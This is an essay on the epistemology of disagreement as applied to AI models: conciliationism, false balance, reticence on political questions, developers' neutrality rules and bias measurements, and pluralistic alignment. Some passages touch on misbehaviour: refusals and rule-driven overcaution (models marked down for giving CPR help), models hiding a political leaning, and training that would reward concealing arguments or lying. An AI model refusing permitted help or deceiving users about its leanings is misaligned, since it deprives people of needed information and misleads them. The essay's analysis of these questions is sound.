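Capable philosophers reject conciliationism, so it seems to require its own supporters to become less sure of it. Knoks gives an example in *Conciliatory reasoning, self-defeat, and abstract argumentation*. A person believes in free will and also believes that people should suspend judgment when a peer disagrees. Milo, an expert on free will, thinks it doesn't exist. Evelyn, an expert on disagreement, thinks people should keep their well-reasoned beliefs when a peer disagrees. The person should give up the belief in free will because Milo disagrees with it. But they should also give up the rule that requires this, because Evelyn disagrees with the rule, and then they may keep the belief.

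The right reasons view avoids the problem because, on that view, disagreement is never a reason to become less confident. In his earlier paper, Kelly found it unsettling that many of his peers rejected his thesis, but he didn't regard that as a reason to doubt it. His later view requires people to move somewhat towards their peers' opinions, so it faces a version of the same problem.

Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, replies that conciliationists should make an exception for disputes about how to respond to disagreement. He compares their rule to a magazine that reviews toasters, cars and consumer magazines. Its editors have to rank it first among the magazines, because they can't consistently recommend their own advice on toasters while claiming that a rival's contrary advice is better.

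Weintraub, in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, objects that the editors can't simply award their own magazine first place. It has to earn that rank in the tests they use for every other product, and conciliationism seems to fail its own test. She also cites Christensen's objection that people are no less prone to mistakes on this topic than on others. Blessenohl, in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, likewise finds no good justification for exempting conciliationism from its own test.

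Weintraub's own solution is to settle the dispute about the rule before using it, as a driver who suspects the brakes should check them before setting off. The person in Knoks's example would first decide how far Evelyn's disagreement weakens the rule, then apply the weakened rule to the disagreement with Milo. This order removes the contradiction.

Weintraub cites a calculation by the philosopher Matt Weiner of how far the rule should weaken. Suppose one philosopher is certain of the equal weight view, and a peer is certain that nobody should ever move. Let x be the first philosopher's credence in equal weight after they meet. If equal weight is correct, x should be 0.5, halfway between 1 and 0. If the peer is correct, x should stay at 1. Weighting the two recommendations by how likely each view is to be correct gives:

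x = 0.5x + 1(1 − x), so x = 2/3

The philosopher can then use the same weights in other disputes. If her credence in some claim is 0.8 and a peer's is 0.2, she would move to 0.5 under equal weight and stay at 0.8 if she stood firm. Giving the first a weight of two-thirds and the second a weight of one-third yields 0.6. Conciliationism therefore becomes more moderate when applied to itself, but it isn't self-defeating.

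A rule can also be correct even if its supporters sometimes have to doubt it. Christensen imagines someone who has thought about a claim for ten minutes and then learns that 1,000 people, most of them cleverer and better informed, have independently reached the opposite conclusion after long study. Surely that person should give way. But if 1,000 such people also rejected the principle that one should give way in such cases, the principle would require its own supporters to abandon it.

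A developer can adopt Elga's exception just by training an assistant to follow a rule about disagreement and never reconsider that rule. The staff who choose the rule still have to decide what to do if they disagree about it.

### Who counts as a model's peer

Whether two parties are peers depends on the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists factors such as ability, evidence, background knowledge, time and bias, and says that an advantage in one can make up for a shortfall in another. A rater comparing two answers about a drug interaction may have a few minutes and no medical training, while the model has learned from a great deal of medical text. On that question, the rater is probably less reliable than the model, and a pharmacologist who has studied the drug for years is probably more reliable than the model. But the rater might be better than either at judging whether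 a worried patient would understand the answer.

Forecasting is one of the few areas in which people can compare records directly. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December 2026, Ben Wilson reports a comparison by the forecasting platform Metaculus on questions from May to August. A team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points in spring 2025. These results don't show that a single assistant is as good as a professional forecaster, or how reliable any model is on questions that no event will settle, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat.

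Some philosophers doubt that a model can be an expert. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that expertise is connected with understanding, and that AI systems can't have it however accurate their predictions are. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) answer a related objection to comparing AI with human experts. They explain that the comparison is meant to show only that people could have reason to trust AI as an authority, not that AI is an expert. They add that AI may be a new case in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. The label may not matter much for handling disagreement. Two watches can be equally reliable without understanding anything about time, and a person who sees them show different times still has to take both seriously.

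Often nobody knows which side is better placed to judge. The encyclopedia suggests treating such cases like disagreements between peers, because neither side has a good reason to favor its own view. Many political or moral disputes between a model and its informed trainers are probably like this, since neither can point to a record of correct answers.

### False balance

Giving a small minority as much space as a large majority can create false balance, the impression that informed people are evenly divided when they aren't. Suppose 97 of 100 specialists accept a claim and three reject it. A television debate with one speaker from each side suggests an even split. An assistant can create the same false impression by giving each side a paragraph of equal length.

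A conciliationist wouldn't recommend this, because they would count all 100 specialists. But if lay raters split evenly on the claim, or prefer replies that present both sides, training may still teach the assistant to sound undecided about something that specialists consider almost settled.

If 97 specialists accept a claim and three reject it, an assistant that followed the evidence would state the claim as firmly as the evidence allowed and explain why the three disagree. It wouldn't automatically be 97% confident, because the majority may all have relied on one flawed study, or the dissenters may have noticed an error that everyone else overlooked. In most fields, though, such a split is a strong reason to expect that the evidence favors the majority, and an assistant that thinks otherwise should first suspect that it has misread the evidence.

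### Errors from training

The main danger in telling an assistant to follow the evidence is that it may misjudge the evidence without any sign that it has. Kelly points out that bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning to the person doing it. A model has a similar problem, whether or not it feels anything. If its training text overstates the case for one side, the model may learn both the mistaken conclusion and the habits of judgment that make the conclusion look sound. It may then give the same answer when asked to check its work. This is a realistic worry for political questions, because Ceron and colleagues found a strong correlation between the stances in training data and the stances of models.

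Users may not catch such errors either. Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) examines the proposal that a sufficiently reliable AI system's output should replace a user's own reasons instead of adding to them. Philosophers already object that deferring to human authorities in this way can become uncritical and entrench mistakes. Lange argues that these objections are stronger for AI because its workings are opaque and its authority reinforces itself.

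Deferring to raters wouldn't remove the danger, because raters make mistakes too, and the model would learn those instead. The model may already share some of their mistakes, in which case their agreement with it would confirm very little. A better check comes from sources that had no part in the training, such as forecast outcomes, new studies, or outside specialists.

The total evidence view allows such checks. Like Christensen in the case of the drugged doctor, Kelly holds that people who have been drinking should be less confident than usual, even if their reasoning happens to be flawless. If a developer finds that a model regularly overstates the evidence for one side on questions with known answers, the developer has a similar reason to lower the model's confidence on related questions whose answers nobody knows.

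### The three questions again

On the social media question, the two camps of well-informed trainers had credences of 0.6 and 0.2, which averaged to 0.4. If the studies support 0.2, the right reasons view implies that the assistant should call an effect of that size unlikely, whatever the other camp thinks. The total evidence view gives 0.3 under the earlier formula, if each camp counts as one opinion. In practice, nobody can derive an exact credence from these studies. The assistant should base its doubt on the studies' weaknesses and tell the user what they are.

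If moral arguments can count as evidence, the assistant should judge the arguments about factory-farmed meat on their merits. It might conclude that eating the meat is probably wrong because the animals suffer severely and most shoppers could easily eat something else, and it could then say so even if nearly all its raters eat meat. Most people learned to eat meat from their families, so the number who do adds little independent support for the practice. But no future event will show whether the assistant weighed the arguments correctly, so a mistake learned in training is harder to catch here than in forecasting.

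On abortion, the assistant should treat each part of the question separately. It could be firm about a medical risk that good studies have measured, and more cautious about the effects of a ban where the data are poor. Its confidence about the moral status of the fetus should depend on the strength of the arguments. If the arguments as a whole clearly favored one side, the right reasons view would support a firm verdict on whether abortion should be legal, even if half the trainers rejected that verdict. On the total evidence view, the assistant should soften it if those trainers were well informed and had reached their opinions independently.

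## The case for keeping the model's own verdict back

Conciliationists and their critics disagree about how confident an assistant should be, but both would let it state its conclusion. A reticent assistant would leave its conclusion out of the reply, regardless of how it reached that conclusion, much as a civics teacher might explain an election without revealing how they vote.

### Assertion under disagreement

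People who assert a claim present it as true, and many philosophers think they may do so only if they meet some standard. The best-known proposal is the knowledge norm, under which people should assert only what they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* lists two kinds of support for it. The first is that sentences such as "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sound odd. The second is that a listener can naturally challenge an assertion by asking how the speaker knows.

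If disagreement can destroy knowledge, then on this norm it can also make an assertion improper. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has defended a sceptical conclusion about what he calls systematic peer disagreements. These are widespread, entrenched and non-local, meaning they extend beyond a single claim to many related ones. The dispute over abortion seems systematic, because many people hold each position, decades of argument haven't brought them together, and they also disagree about related matters such as the status of the fetus and the limits of the law. The two diners' dispute isn't systematic, because it concerns one sum and a calculator could end it.

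*Assertion*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Goldberg's book of that name, describes a puzzle. It seems that people may assert something only if they meet some epistemic standard, and that nobody in a systematic peer disagreement meets it. Yet people in such disagreements sometimes make proper assertions. Goldberg imagines a philosopher, Yang, who states and defends a thesis before a large group of peers, some of whom hold opposing theses. Yang surely does nothing wrong.

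One answer is that the standard depends on the setting. Everyone at Yang's talk knows the thesis is disputed, and nobody will leave thinking the talk has settled it. A user asking an assistant may not know that informed people disagree, and may want an answer to rely on. Yang's excuse therefore doesn't clearly apply to the assistant.

The knowledge norm is controversial. In *The truth about assertion and retraction*, Kneer and Marsili review experiments suggesting that people don't expect speakers to assert only truths. That counts against the norm, because nobody can know something false. Some philosophers think it is acceptable to assert a claim on weak evidence if the claim is informative enough.

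Even if the norm is correct, it only rules out flat assertion. An assistant could still say that abortion should probably be legal early in pregnancy, because a speaker can know that something is probable without knowing that it is true. The argument therefore supports hedging more clearly than silence. It would support silence only if the disagreement also left the assistant unable to say what is probable, which is more plausible for the moral status of the fetus than for the effects of social media.

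### One voice and many listeners

When a citizen argues for legal abortion, other citizens argue back, but an assistant gives its opinion to an enormous number of people in private conversations where nobody else can reply. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) cites an experiment in which talking to several models moved people's stated voting intentions by up to two percentage points, and asks which side an AI should favor in every election worldwide.

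When a widely used model misjudges a policy, every user who trusts the model may repeat the same error. If 1,000 columnists misjudged the policy in different ways, many of their errors would cancel out. Relying on the same model also makes users' opinions less independent, so agreement among them is weaker evidence, as it was among the raters who relied on the same newspaper.

But an assistant that talks to millions of people spreads its good answers as widely as its bad ones. It does a lot of good, for example, by firmly telling them that a well-tested vaccine is safe. The argument for reticence therefore needs more than scale, such as a high risk of undetected error or a reason to want people to reach their own conclusions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives a reason of the second kind, that a model fails to respect the user's independence when it argues more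 persuasively for one side.

An assistant that keeps its own verdict back can still give users facts and arguments that change their minds. Stray considers training a model to have no effect on how people vote. Such training would reward the model for hiding a good argument, or even lying, whenever the truth might persuade someone.

### The question of a mandate

Voters can remove a legislator whose position on abortion they reject, but they can't remove the staff who write an assistant's rules. On this argument, a company shouldn't use its product to settle political questions, even if its staff have the right answers. A judge with well-founded opinions about tax policy likewise shouldn't announce them from the bench.

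OpenAI gives a related reason for having its models follow instructions. If the models instead chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it argues, OpenAI would be in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." OpenAI is discussing instructions there, but the same worry applies to verdicts on abortion.

Newspapers, like AI companies, have no mandate, and many endorse candidates. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, include companies' free speech rights among the considerations against neutrality. But a company with a right to state its views can still have good reasons not to. Readers often know a newspaper's politics and can buy a different paper. People choose an AI assistant mainly for other purposes, such as fixing a spreadsheet, and may then ask it about abortion.

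The argument from mandate is weakest on factual questions, because nobody needs a mandate to report what a study found. It is also weaker for private choices such as what to eat, although a company might still hesitate to tell all its users how to live.

### What developers tell their models to do

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, included "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the model's default behaviors. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes a revision under which the model should avoid steering users with an agenda but still explore any topic from any perspective and give critical feedback when appropriate. No idea is off limits unless discussing it would cause significant harm. OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that only an explicit instruction can override. It also promises never to intentionally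 compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, through system messages, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

Anthropic wants Claude to avoid offering unsolicited political opinions and to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones. When asked for the best case for a position, Claude should usually be able to give one that supporters would recognize as their own. It should be factually accurate on every topic and try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

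Anthropic puts these aims into Claude's system prompt and trains the model on written character traits, using reinforcement learning to reward replies that fit them. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to give information or discuss perspectives without taking sides on subjects including abortion, gun control and immigration. The aims rule out only unsolicited opinions, but this second trait seems to rule out opinions users ask for as well.

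The model needs considerable judgment to follow these instructions. One trait is to avoid strong partisan stances on issues that it believes are complex and open to reasonable disagreement, so it must first decide which issues those are. Another is not to push people to challenge their perspectives, which could conflict with accuracy when a user's political opinion rests on a factual mistake. The policy's reach is also limited, because businesses that build products on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage rules.

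Models don't always follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested 16 models released by early 2025. When judged by their own developer's model, Anthropic's models followed Anthropic's rules about 82% of the time, and OpenAI's models followed OpenAI's rules about 76% of the time. Some failures came from a rule's wording. For example, judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR because OpenAI's rule called for a disclaimer and generic advice.

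### How developers measure political bias

Anthropic tests even-handedness with pairs of prompts that ask for help from opposing political perspectives. Its November 2025 test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and only bullet points for the other would get a low score.

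Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, more than any other model, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35%. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt and the others ran with one, which Anthropic says can make an appreciable difference. The test covered mainly US politics and only single replies to short prompts.

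When Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against others, GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of individual judgments about even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise reached only 85% agreement. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one reply merely noted that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude failed such pairs because that reply hadn't done what the user asked.

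A high score on the test doesn't show that a model keeps its opinions to itself. A model that told every user they were right would treat both sides alike and might score well. The test also rewards giving both sides similarly strong evidence, which is a poor goal when the evidence favors one of them. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. So many models now score near the maximum that the test does little to distinguish them.

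OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) measures reticence more directly. The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, then graded each reply from 0 to 1 for bias. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
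- amplifying the user's political stance
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully without a request to do so
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

The third fault, which OpenAI calls "personal political expression," means that a reply counts as unbiased only if the model keeps its own political opinions out of it. This was also one of the most common faults. Older models had bias scores as high as 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI's own reference answers didn't score zero either. Charged prompts produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect.

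OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't political, so the estimate is weak evidence of how the model handles abortion. If one response in 1,000 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that one political response in ten was biased.

Many of GPT-5.5's answers to Timoneda's scripted users would presumably count as biased under OpenAI's definition, because the model seldom declined to take a position. That may be partly because the users pressed it.

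### Opinions in writing tasks

A model can also express an opinion without presenting it as its own. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write speeches, policy briefs, social media captions and other texts before Sweden's election in September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 tasks and three framings, and collected 148,302 responses. An AI classifier sorted the texts by how far they supported the proposal. This table shows for how many of the 107 proposals most texts fell into one category when the prompt was neutral.

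| Model | Neutral or ambivalent | Only or mostly supportive | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 77 | 7 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 55 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 48 |

No model opposed any proposal in most of its texts. The wording of the prompts may help explain this, since one prompt the researchers give as an example of neutral wording asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. When prompts explicitly called a proposal a good or bad idea, the models usually wrote what the user wanted. The figures therefore describe a default that users can easily change. Bruinsma and colleagues had also not yet finished checking the classifier against human coders.

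The models differed more on particular issues. On a scale from −2 to +2, Grok scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged −0.03. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 and the others averaged +0.83. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, but no difference in their distances from the parties remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

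A policy that applies only to direct questions would miss most of this. An assistant could decline to say whether Sweden should adopt the euro, then write a speech supporting adoption when a user asks for one on the subject. The speech expresses the user's opinion if the user chose that side, but otherwise the model chose it.

### Neutrality in federal contracts

The US government requires the language models it buys to be politically neutral. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which requires agencies to buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles." The first, truth-seeking, includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output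 unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

The order doesn't quite require reticence. Vendors can be open about such judgments by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations, so a model with a declared viewpoint could apparently qualify. The order also takes sides by calling diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma and placing unconscious bias and systemic racism under that heading. Many people who use those concepts think they describe facts and wouldn't regard a model that avoided them as neutral.

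The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, in December 2025. It required agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. Agencies must obtain basic documents about each model and a way for users to report violations. They may also ask for a vendor's bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts, and for the instructions that govern replies when reliable information conflicts. National security systems are exempt, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate their own models and requires changes to existing contracts only where practicable.

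The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, then drafted a standard contract clause. Its March 2026 draft called diversity, equity and inclusion a dogma. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft dropped that reference but kept the principles. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organizations warned that the draft did not define neutrality, so an administration could pressure developers to adapt their models to its politics.

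*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the final clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and that formal rulemaking will follow. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause drops most mentions of the principles and the ban on building in partisan judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The clause therefore bases uncertainty on the quality of the information rather than on how many people disagree.

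The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content." In *'Hallelujah'*, Will (2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who doesn't know exactly what that phrase means and worries that officials could use it to reject content they dislike.

### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible. A moderate position is still a political position, and the ideal of neutrality favors values such as tolerance and civility. A model also learns from text and raters with political leanings. Even a model that was neutral on average could give a biased answer in a particular conversation, because its replies vary.

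Silence has political effects too, and Fisher and colleagues argue that it favors whichever side is already stronger. If an assistant declines to say whether abortion should be legal, it leaves existing opinion and law undisturbed, which helps opponents of abortion in some places and supporters in others. Users can also read a plain fact as taking a side. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, and the model replies that the current share is 30%, which the user may take as an endorsement of that figure.

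A defender of reticence can accept all of this, because the argument from mandate depends only on neutral intent, which Fisher and colleagues distinguish from neutral consequences. A civil servant who keeps quiet during an election may affect it by doing so, but hasn't used the office to promote a candidate. Intentions are hard to verify, however, so users have to rely partly on tests of what the model writes.

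A harder problem is deciding which questions an assistant should be reticent about. In the United States in 1850, a developer following public opinion would have classed slavery as a contested question. A reticent assistant would then have set out the slaveholders' case alongside the abolitionists' and given no verdict. To avoid this, a developer has to decide that some widely held positions don't deserve such treatment, which is itself a moral and political judgment. But the same example can also count in favor of reticence, because an assistant that learned its verdicts from the text and raters of 1850 might well have defended slavery to a great many people.

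Fisher and colleagues conclude that neutrality is a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. An assistant could refuse to answer, avoid the question by giving related information, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label the bias in its own reply. A developer could give all users much the same answer, match each user with a model that shares their politics, or describe the whole system's bias openly. The eighth approach is to have many models with different leanings. Each approach has drawbacks. Refusing can deprive people of information they need, such as what their rights are, and refusing only one side's requests is itself a bias. Presenting every reasonable view comes closest to reticence, but it makes replies long, requires someone to decide what is reasonable, and can make weak positions seem more credible than they are.

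### Hiding a view

Withholding a verdict may also mislead users about the model. Suppose training has produced an assistant that would usually favor one side on abortion if it had to choose. That leaning can still affect which arguments it puts first, which studies it mentions and how it describes them. Stray points out that a text can deceive through omission and framing even if every statement in it is true. Users who believed the assistant was neutral might not allow for its leaning, though they could if they knew its opinion.

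One trait calls for Claude to answer so that nobody could identify its politics. Training for this trait could remove a political leaning, or it could only make the leaning harder to notice, which would deprive users of a warning sign. Comparing replies to paired prompts may reveal differences in length or quality, but is less likely to detect a fact that the model leaves out of both.

Disclosure would help but isn't a complete remedy. Fisher and colleagues note that content labeled as biased can still do harm. A statement such as "I lean towards legal abortion" also gives users the opinion that reticence would withhold. A developer could instead publish bias test results and let the assistant refer to them when a user asks.

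A reticent assistant also has to be honest about itself. It can tell the user that it would rather not give a verdict on abortion, but it shouldn't claim to have no leaning if tests show that it has one, or pretend that the arguments are evenly balanced if it would judge otherwise.

### An answer each side would call fair

Stray proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. Researchers would show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their view, given that it may also include others. Respondents can approve of an answer without agreeing with it. The best answer is the one with the highest approval rate shared by all sides.

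Suppose 85% of people who want abortion legal approve of one answer about it, as do 15% of those who want it banned. A second answer gets 55% approval from each side, and a third, which avoids the subject, gets 20% from each. By this standard, the second answer is best. Developers could also train a model to predict these judgments, much as a reward model predicts which answer a rater will prefer.

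Stray illustrates the idea with three answers that a small Llama model gave about whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. One answer was that it wasn't, another was that it might be, and the third gave arguments for both positions. He expects the third to come closest to the standard but didn't run the survey. He also warns that the best possible score on such a question could be as low as 20% on each side, because people with strong opinions tend to see even careful coverage as biased.

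The standard lets researchers measure neutrality instead of arguing about what it means, and it would expose answers that only appear balanced. It still depends on who counts as a side. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, regardless of the groups' relative size, and thinks a survey could handle perhaps three to five groups. He would usually leave out the case for a flat earth, but include it for a user who believes the earth is flat. Someone could exploit this rule for choosing sides by planting text that makes a fringe position look popular.

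An answer that both sides approve of can still be inaccurate. Stray expects people who value accuracy to reject an answer that omits important evidence, but both sides might accept one that leaves out a fact embarrassing to both. If one side rejects a well-supported finding, requiring its approval could push the assistant to play that finding down. The standard is therefore better suited to disputes about values than to disputes about facts.

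### Applying reticence to the examples

If asked about the effects of social media, a strictly reticent assistant would explain why the studies leave the question open but withhold its own estimate. The reasons for withholding it are weak here, because estimating an effect requires no political mandate and a hedged estimate satisfies the norms of assertion. A developer could reasonably limit reticence to questions of value and let the assistant say how likely it thinks an effect of a given size is.

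An assistant could describe the conditions on factory farms plainly, including details that make meat-eaters uncomfortable. It would set out the main arguments about animal suffering, human interests and a shopper's responsibility without saying whether eating the meat is wrong. Eating meat isn't among the controversial subjects Anthropic names, so a model trained on those traits would have to decide whether its rule against taking sides applies.

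Abortion is the clearest case for reticence. The assistant would state medical findings as firmly as the evidence allows and present each side's case in terms its supporters would accept. If a user pressed for a verdict, it would say that it was choosing not to give one, regardless of the user's politics.

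## The case for reporting how opinion divides

A reticent assistant explains the arguments about abortion but needn't say how many people accept them. An assistant that acted as a reporter would treat disagreement, including among its trainers, as information the user may want, and report it instead of converting it into a single level of confidence.

If an assistant turns divided opinion into a verdict that the case for legal abortion is evenly balanced, the user can't tell whether most people are unsure or whether two large camps are each nearly certain. A report of opinion is also easier to check than a verdict. Anyone can look up what a poll found, but there is no similar way to check whether the assistant weighed the moral arguments correctly.

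### Three forms of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment aims to build AI systems that represent the variety of people's values and opinions, whereas standard training fits systems to an average preference. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of it.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.

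A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60% of that population thinks abortion should be legal and 1,000 users ask about it, about 600 of them will get that answer.

A steerably pluralistic model adopts a perspective on request. For example, a user could ask how a Catholic theologian or a utilitarian would answer.

Matching a population's answers is useful for simulating people, such as when researchers try out a survey before running it. It would serve individual users badly, because 600 of them would read one verdict and 400 the opposite, and none would learn that opinion was divided. A reporter should instead give the range of answers and their frequencies in the same reply. Sorensen and colleagues similarly suggest remedying false balance by stating the support or certainty for each answer, though they note that models struggle to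 do this. Training may already push models part of the way. According to *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, it gathers content once spread across many of a model's answers into one longer answer.

Steering could help a user who has read the summary and wants to hear more from one side, but models differ greatly in the range of political positions they will express. *POW* (2025) mapped the positions that models expressed when assigned a role. Gemini 2.0 Flash covered 67% of the map and DeepSeek-R1 only 1%.

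### Keeping every label

The idea of treating disagreement as information comes partly from research on annotation. Annotators label examples, for instance by marking posts as hateful or not, and developers train models to reproduce the labels. Developers traditionally collected several labels for each example and kept only the majority's choice. If three of five annotators called a post hateful, developers recorded it as hateful and discarded the other two labels.

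*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on alternatives to this practice. Dawid and Skene's early method (1979) assumes that every example has a single true label that nobody observes. It estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, so reliable annotators count for more. Later methods predict what each annotator would say, and some can handle thousands of annotators who have each labeled only a few examples. Others predict the whole distribution of labels, such as 60% hateful and 40% not. Researchers call the broader approach perspectivism.

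A minority of annotators may know something that the majority doesn't. In one study that Xu and Jurgens cite, members of a community interpreted gang-related language differently from academic annotators. A majority vote among mostly academic annotators would have discarded the members' interpretation. But some disagreement comes from inconsistency. Another study they cite found that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four tasks. A dataset that keeps every label would include those contradictions too.

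### Calibration to human opinion

Researchers usually test a model's calibration by counting a prediction as correct when it matches the majority's label. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue that this is the wrong test when people disagree. If a model's probabilities exactly matched how people would vote, it would give a probability of 0.6 to a label that 60% of them would choose. Its top prediction would always be the majority's label, so the test would count all these predictions as correct and make the model look badly underconfident. The model could pass only by giving that label a probability of 1, which would misrepresent how opinion divides.

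Baan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A perfect predictor of the votes had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, had a lower error of 0.14, even though it got the majority's label wrong about a quarter of the time. A standard adjustment to its confidence cut the error to 0.03, but the average share of votes RoBERTa misplaced fell only from 26% to 22%. The researchers propose directly measuring the gap between a model's probabilities and the votes for each item.

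The argument for reporting how opinion divides is strongest where the right answer depends on how people understand something, such as an ambiguous sentence. But the effect of social media on adolescents doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Suppose 70% of raters accept each of 100 claims about this effect, but only 40 of the claims are true. A model that gave every claim a probability of 0.7 would match the share of raters who accept it and still be badly overconfident.

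### Why a distribution is not a credence

A distribution of opinion describes a group of people, and it does not by itself determine a credence, which describes how likely a claim is to be true. If 70 of 100 raters answer yes to a question, and yes and no were equally likely before anyone voted, that split can still justify very different credences.

| Who the raters are | Odds of yes | Credence in yes |
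|---|---|---|
| 100 people who judged independently, each with a 53% chance of being right | 122 to 1 | 0.99 |
| Groups of 35 and 35 who said yes and 30 who said no, each following its own source with a 70% chance of being right | 2.3 to 1 | 0.7 |
| 70 lay people who said yes because of an article with a 60% chance of being right, and 30 specialists who said no because of a review with a six in seven chance | 1 to 4 | 0.2 |

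As in the earlier examples of independent raters and blocs, opposing votes or groups cancel out. In the first case, 40 yes votes remain, and each multiplies the odds by 0.53/0.47, or about 1.13. In the second, one yes group remains, and its source has a 70% chance of being right, so the credence is 0.7. This equals the share of yes votes only by coincidence, because the same votes would give a credence of 0.8 if each source had an 80% chance of being right. In the third case, the article multiplies the odds by 1.5, but the review divides them by 6.

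Votes also don't show how sure the voters are. If 100 forecasters each think there is a 60% chance of rain, all 100 may say yes when asked whether it will rain. The vote is then unanimous, even though each forecaster is only 60% confident. A reporter should therefore say how confident people are, if they have been asked, as well as which side they take.

Dawid and Skene's method can turn votes into a probability by estimating how reliable each annotator is. But its basic version assumes annotators make their mistakes independently, so annotators who all copied one source would look reliable because they agreed.

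The opposite confusion is also possible. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes an item on which annotators split 60 to 40. A model that predicts the majority's label with 100% confidence is perfectly calibrated by the usual test, but anyone who read that confidence as a forecast of the vote would expect no disagreement.

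### How well models predict disagreement

Polls exist for some contested questions, but an assistant would have to estimate how opinion divides on many others. Ni and colleagues tested how well models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters could estimate the share of annotators who would choose a given label. Of the five datasets they used, one covered hate speech, one covered which chatbot replies people find more helpful, and three covered emotions in online posts.

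The researchers compared conventional models, trained with human feedback, with models trained to reason at length on problems that have checkable answers, such as mathematics. They paid particular attention to items on which at least a third of the annotators disagreed with the majority. When the conventional models reasoned step by step, their estimates for these items were off by about 21 percentage points on average. The models trained to reason were off by about 25 points, and longer reasoning rarely helped.

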